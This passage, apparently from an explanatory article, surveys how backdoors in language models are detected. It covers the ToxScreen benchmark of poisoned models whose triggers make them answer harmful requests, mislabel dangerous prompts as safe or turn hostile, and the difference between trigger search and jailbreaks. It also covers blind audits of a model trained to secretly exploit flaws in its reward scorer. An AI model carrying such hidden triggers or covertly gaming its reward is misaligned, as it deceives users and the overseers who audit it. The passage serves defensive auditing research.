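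Test-makers can guard against this by training the clean models exactly like the poisoned ones, with harmless examples in place of the poison, and by varying the settings in both groups. A stricter test would use models from a team that had no part in building the detector. The linear method is also hard to use in the field because it generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same design, which a saboteur won't supply.

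### ToxScreen

A newer benchmark, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an inspector's real position. It contains roughly 800 poisoned language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The inspector has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted copy of the model and does not know the trigger. The payloads include answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe and turning hostile in tone.

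There were fewer working backdoors than the number of models suggests. In the 70-billion-parameter model, for instance, even the strongest backdoor for a hostile tone worked only 8% of the time.

Three methods had to search for the trigger by adjusting a string of tokens step by step until the model misbehaved. None of them found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

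A much simpler method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. So the experiment shows that a working trigger often stands out once an inspector tries it. Having the trigger on the list isn't much of an advantage when it is a single token, because an inspector could test the whole vocabulary, but it matters a great deal when the trigger is a phrase.

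A trigger's ranking first can also be meaningless. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label unsafe prompts as safe, so the trigger's first place was not evidence of successful detection. With a different payload in the same base model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any string can jailbreak it. That vulnerability is a reason to reject the model, but careless safety training could also cause it.

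To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers added a second measurement of how far a candidate weakens the link between the prompt and the weights behind the relevant behaviour. Filtering on this measurement removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The arithmetic above shows why this kind of independent check is needed. However, the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in describing the method and 0.80 in reporting the results, so it is unclear whether the researchers fixed it in advance.

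The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also say that the most worrying triggers, unlike theirs, would depend on the model's awareness of its situation rather than on a few tokens. One group of their models is already closer to that kind. These models turn negative whenever a certain public figure comes up, so there is no inserted token to search for.

### Blind audits

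In a blind audit, one team plants something in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and gave it to four teams. The three teams that worked out the objective had the model's weights and could search its training data. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed to find the objective.

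Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the task to an AI agent. It succeeded in 13% of runs, and the success rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled findings from many runs. Hughes and colleagues cite newer work in which some altered models admitted to being altered when questioned in the right way.

Such exercises are more realistic than most benchmarks because the auditors don't get a list of candidates. But the hidden objective in Anthropic's model affected many ordinary conversations, so the auditors had many chances to observe it. A payload that appears only with a rare trigger would have given them far fewer. The exercise also used a single model, so it can't show how often the same teams would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in a clean one.

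Adding clean models would fix that, but by the 3/*n* rule, auditors would have to examine 60 of them without one false accusation to show that their false-accusation rate is below 5%. That is hardly practical for teams of people who spend days on each model, but AI auditors make it feasible. In the Lazarus experiment, they examined 103 clean checkpoints. A similar trial would answer most of the questions an owner should ask if the implants came from several outside teams that had access to the same auditors while they worked.
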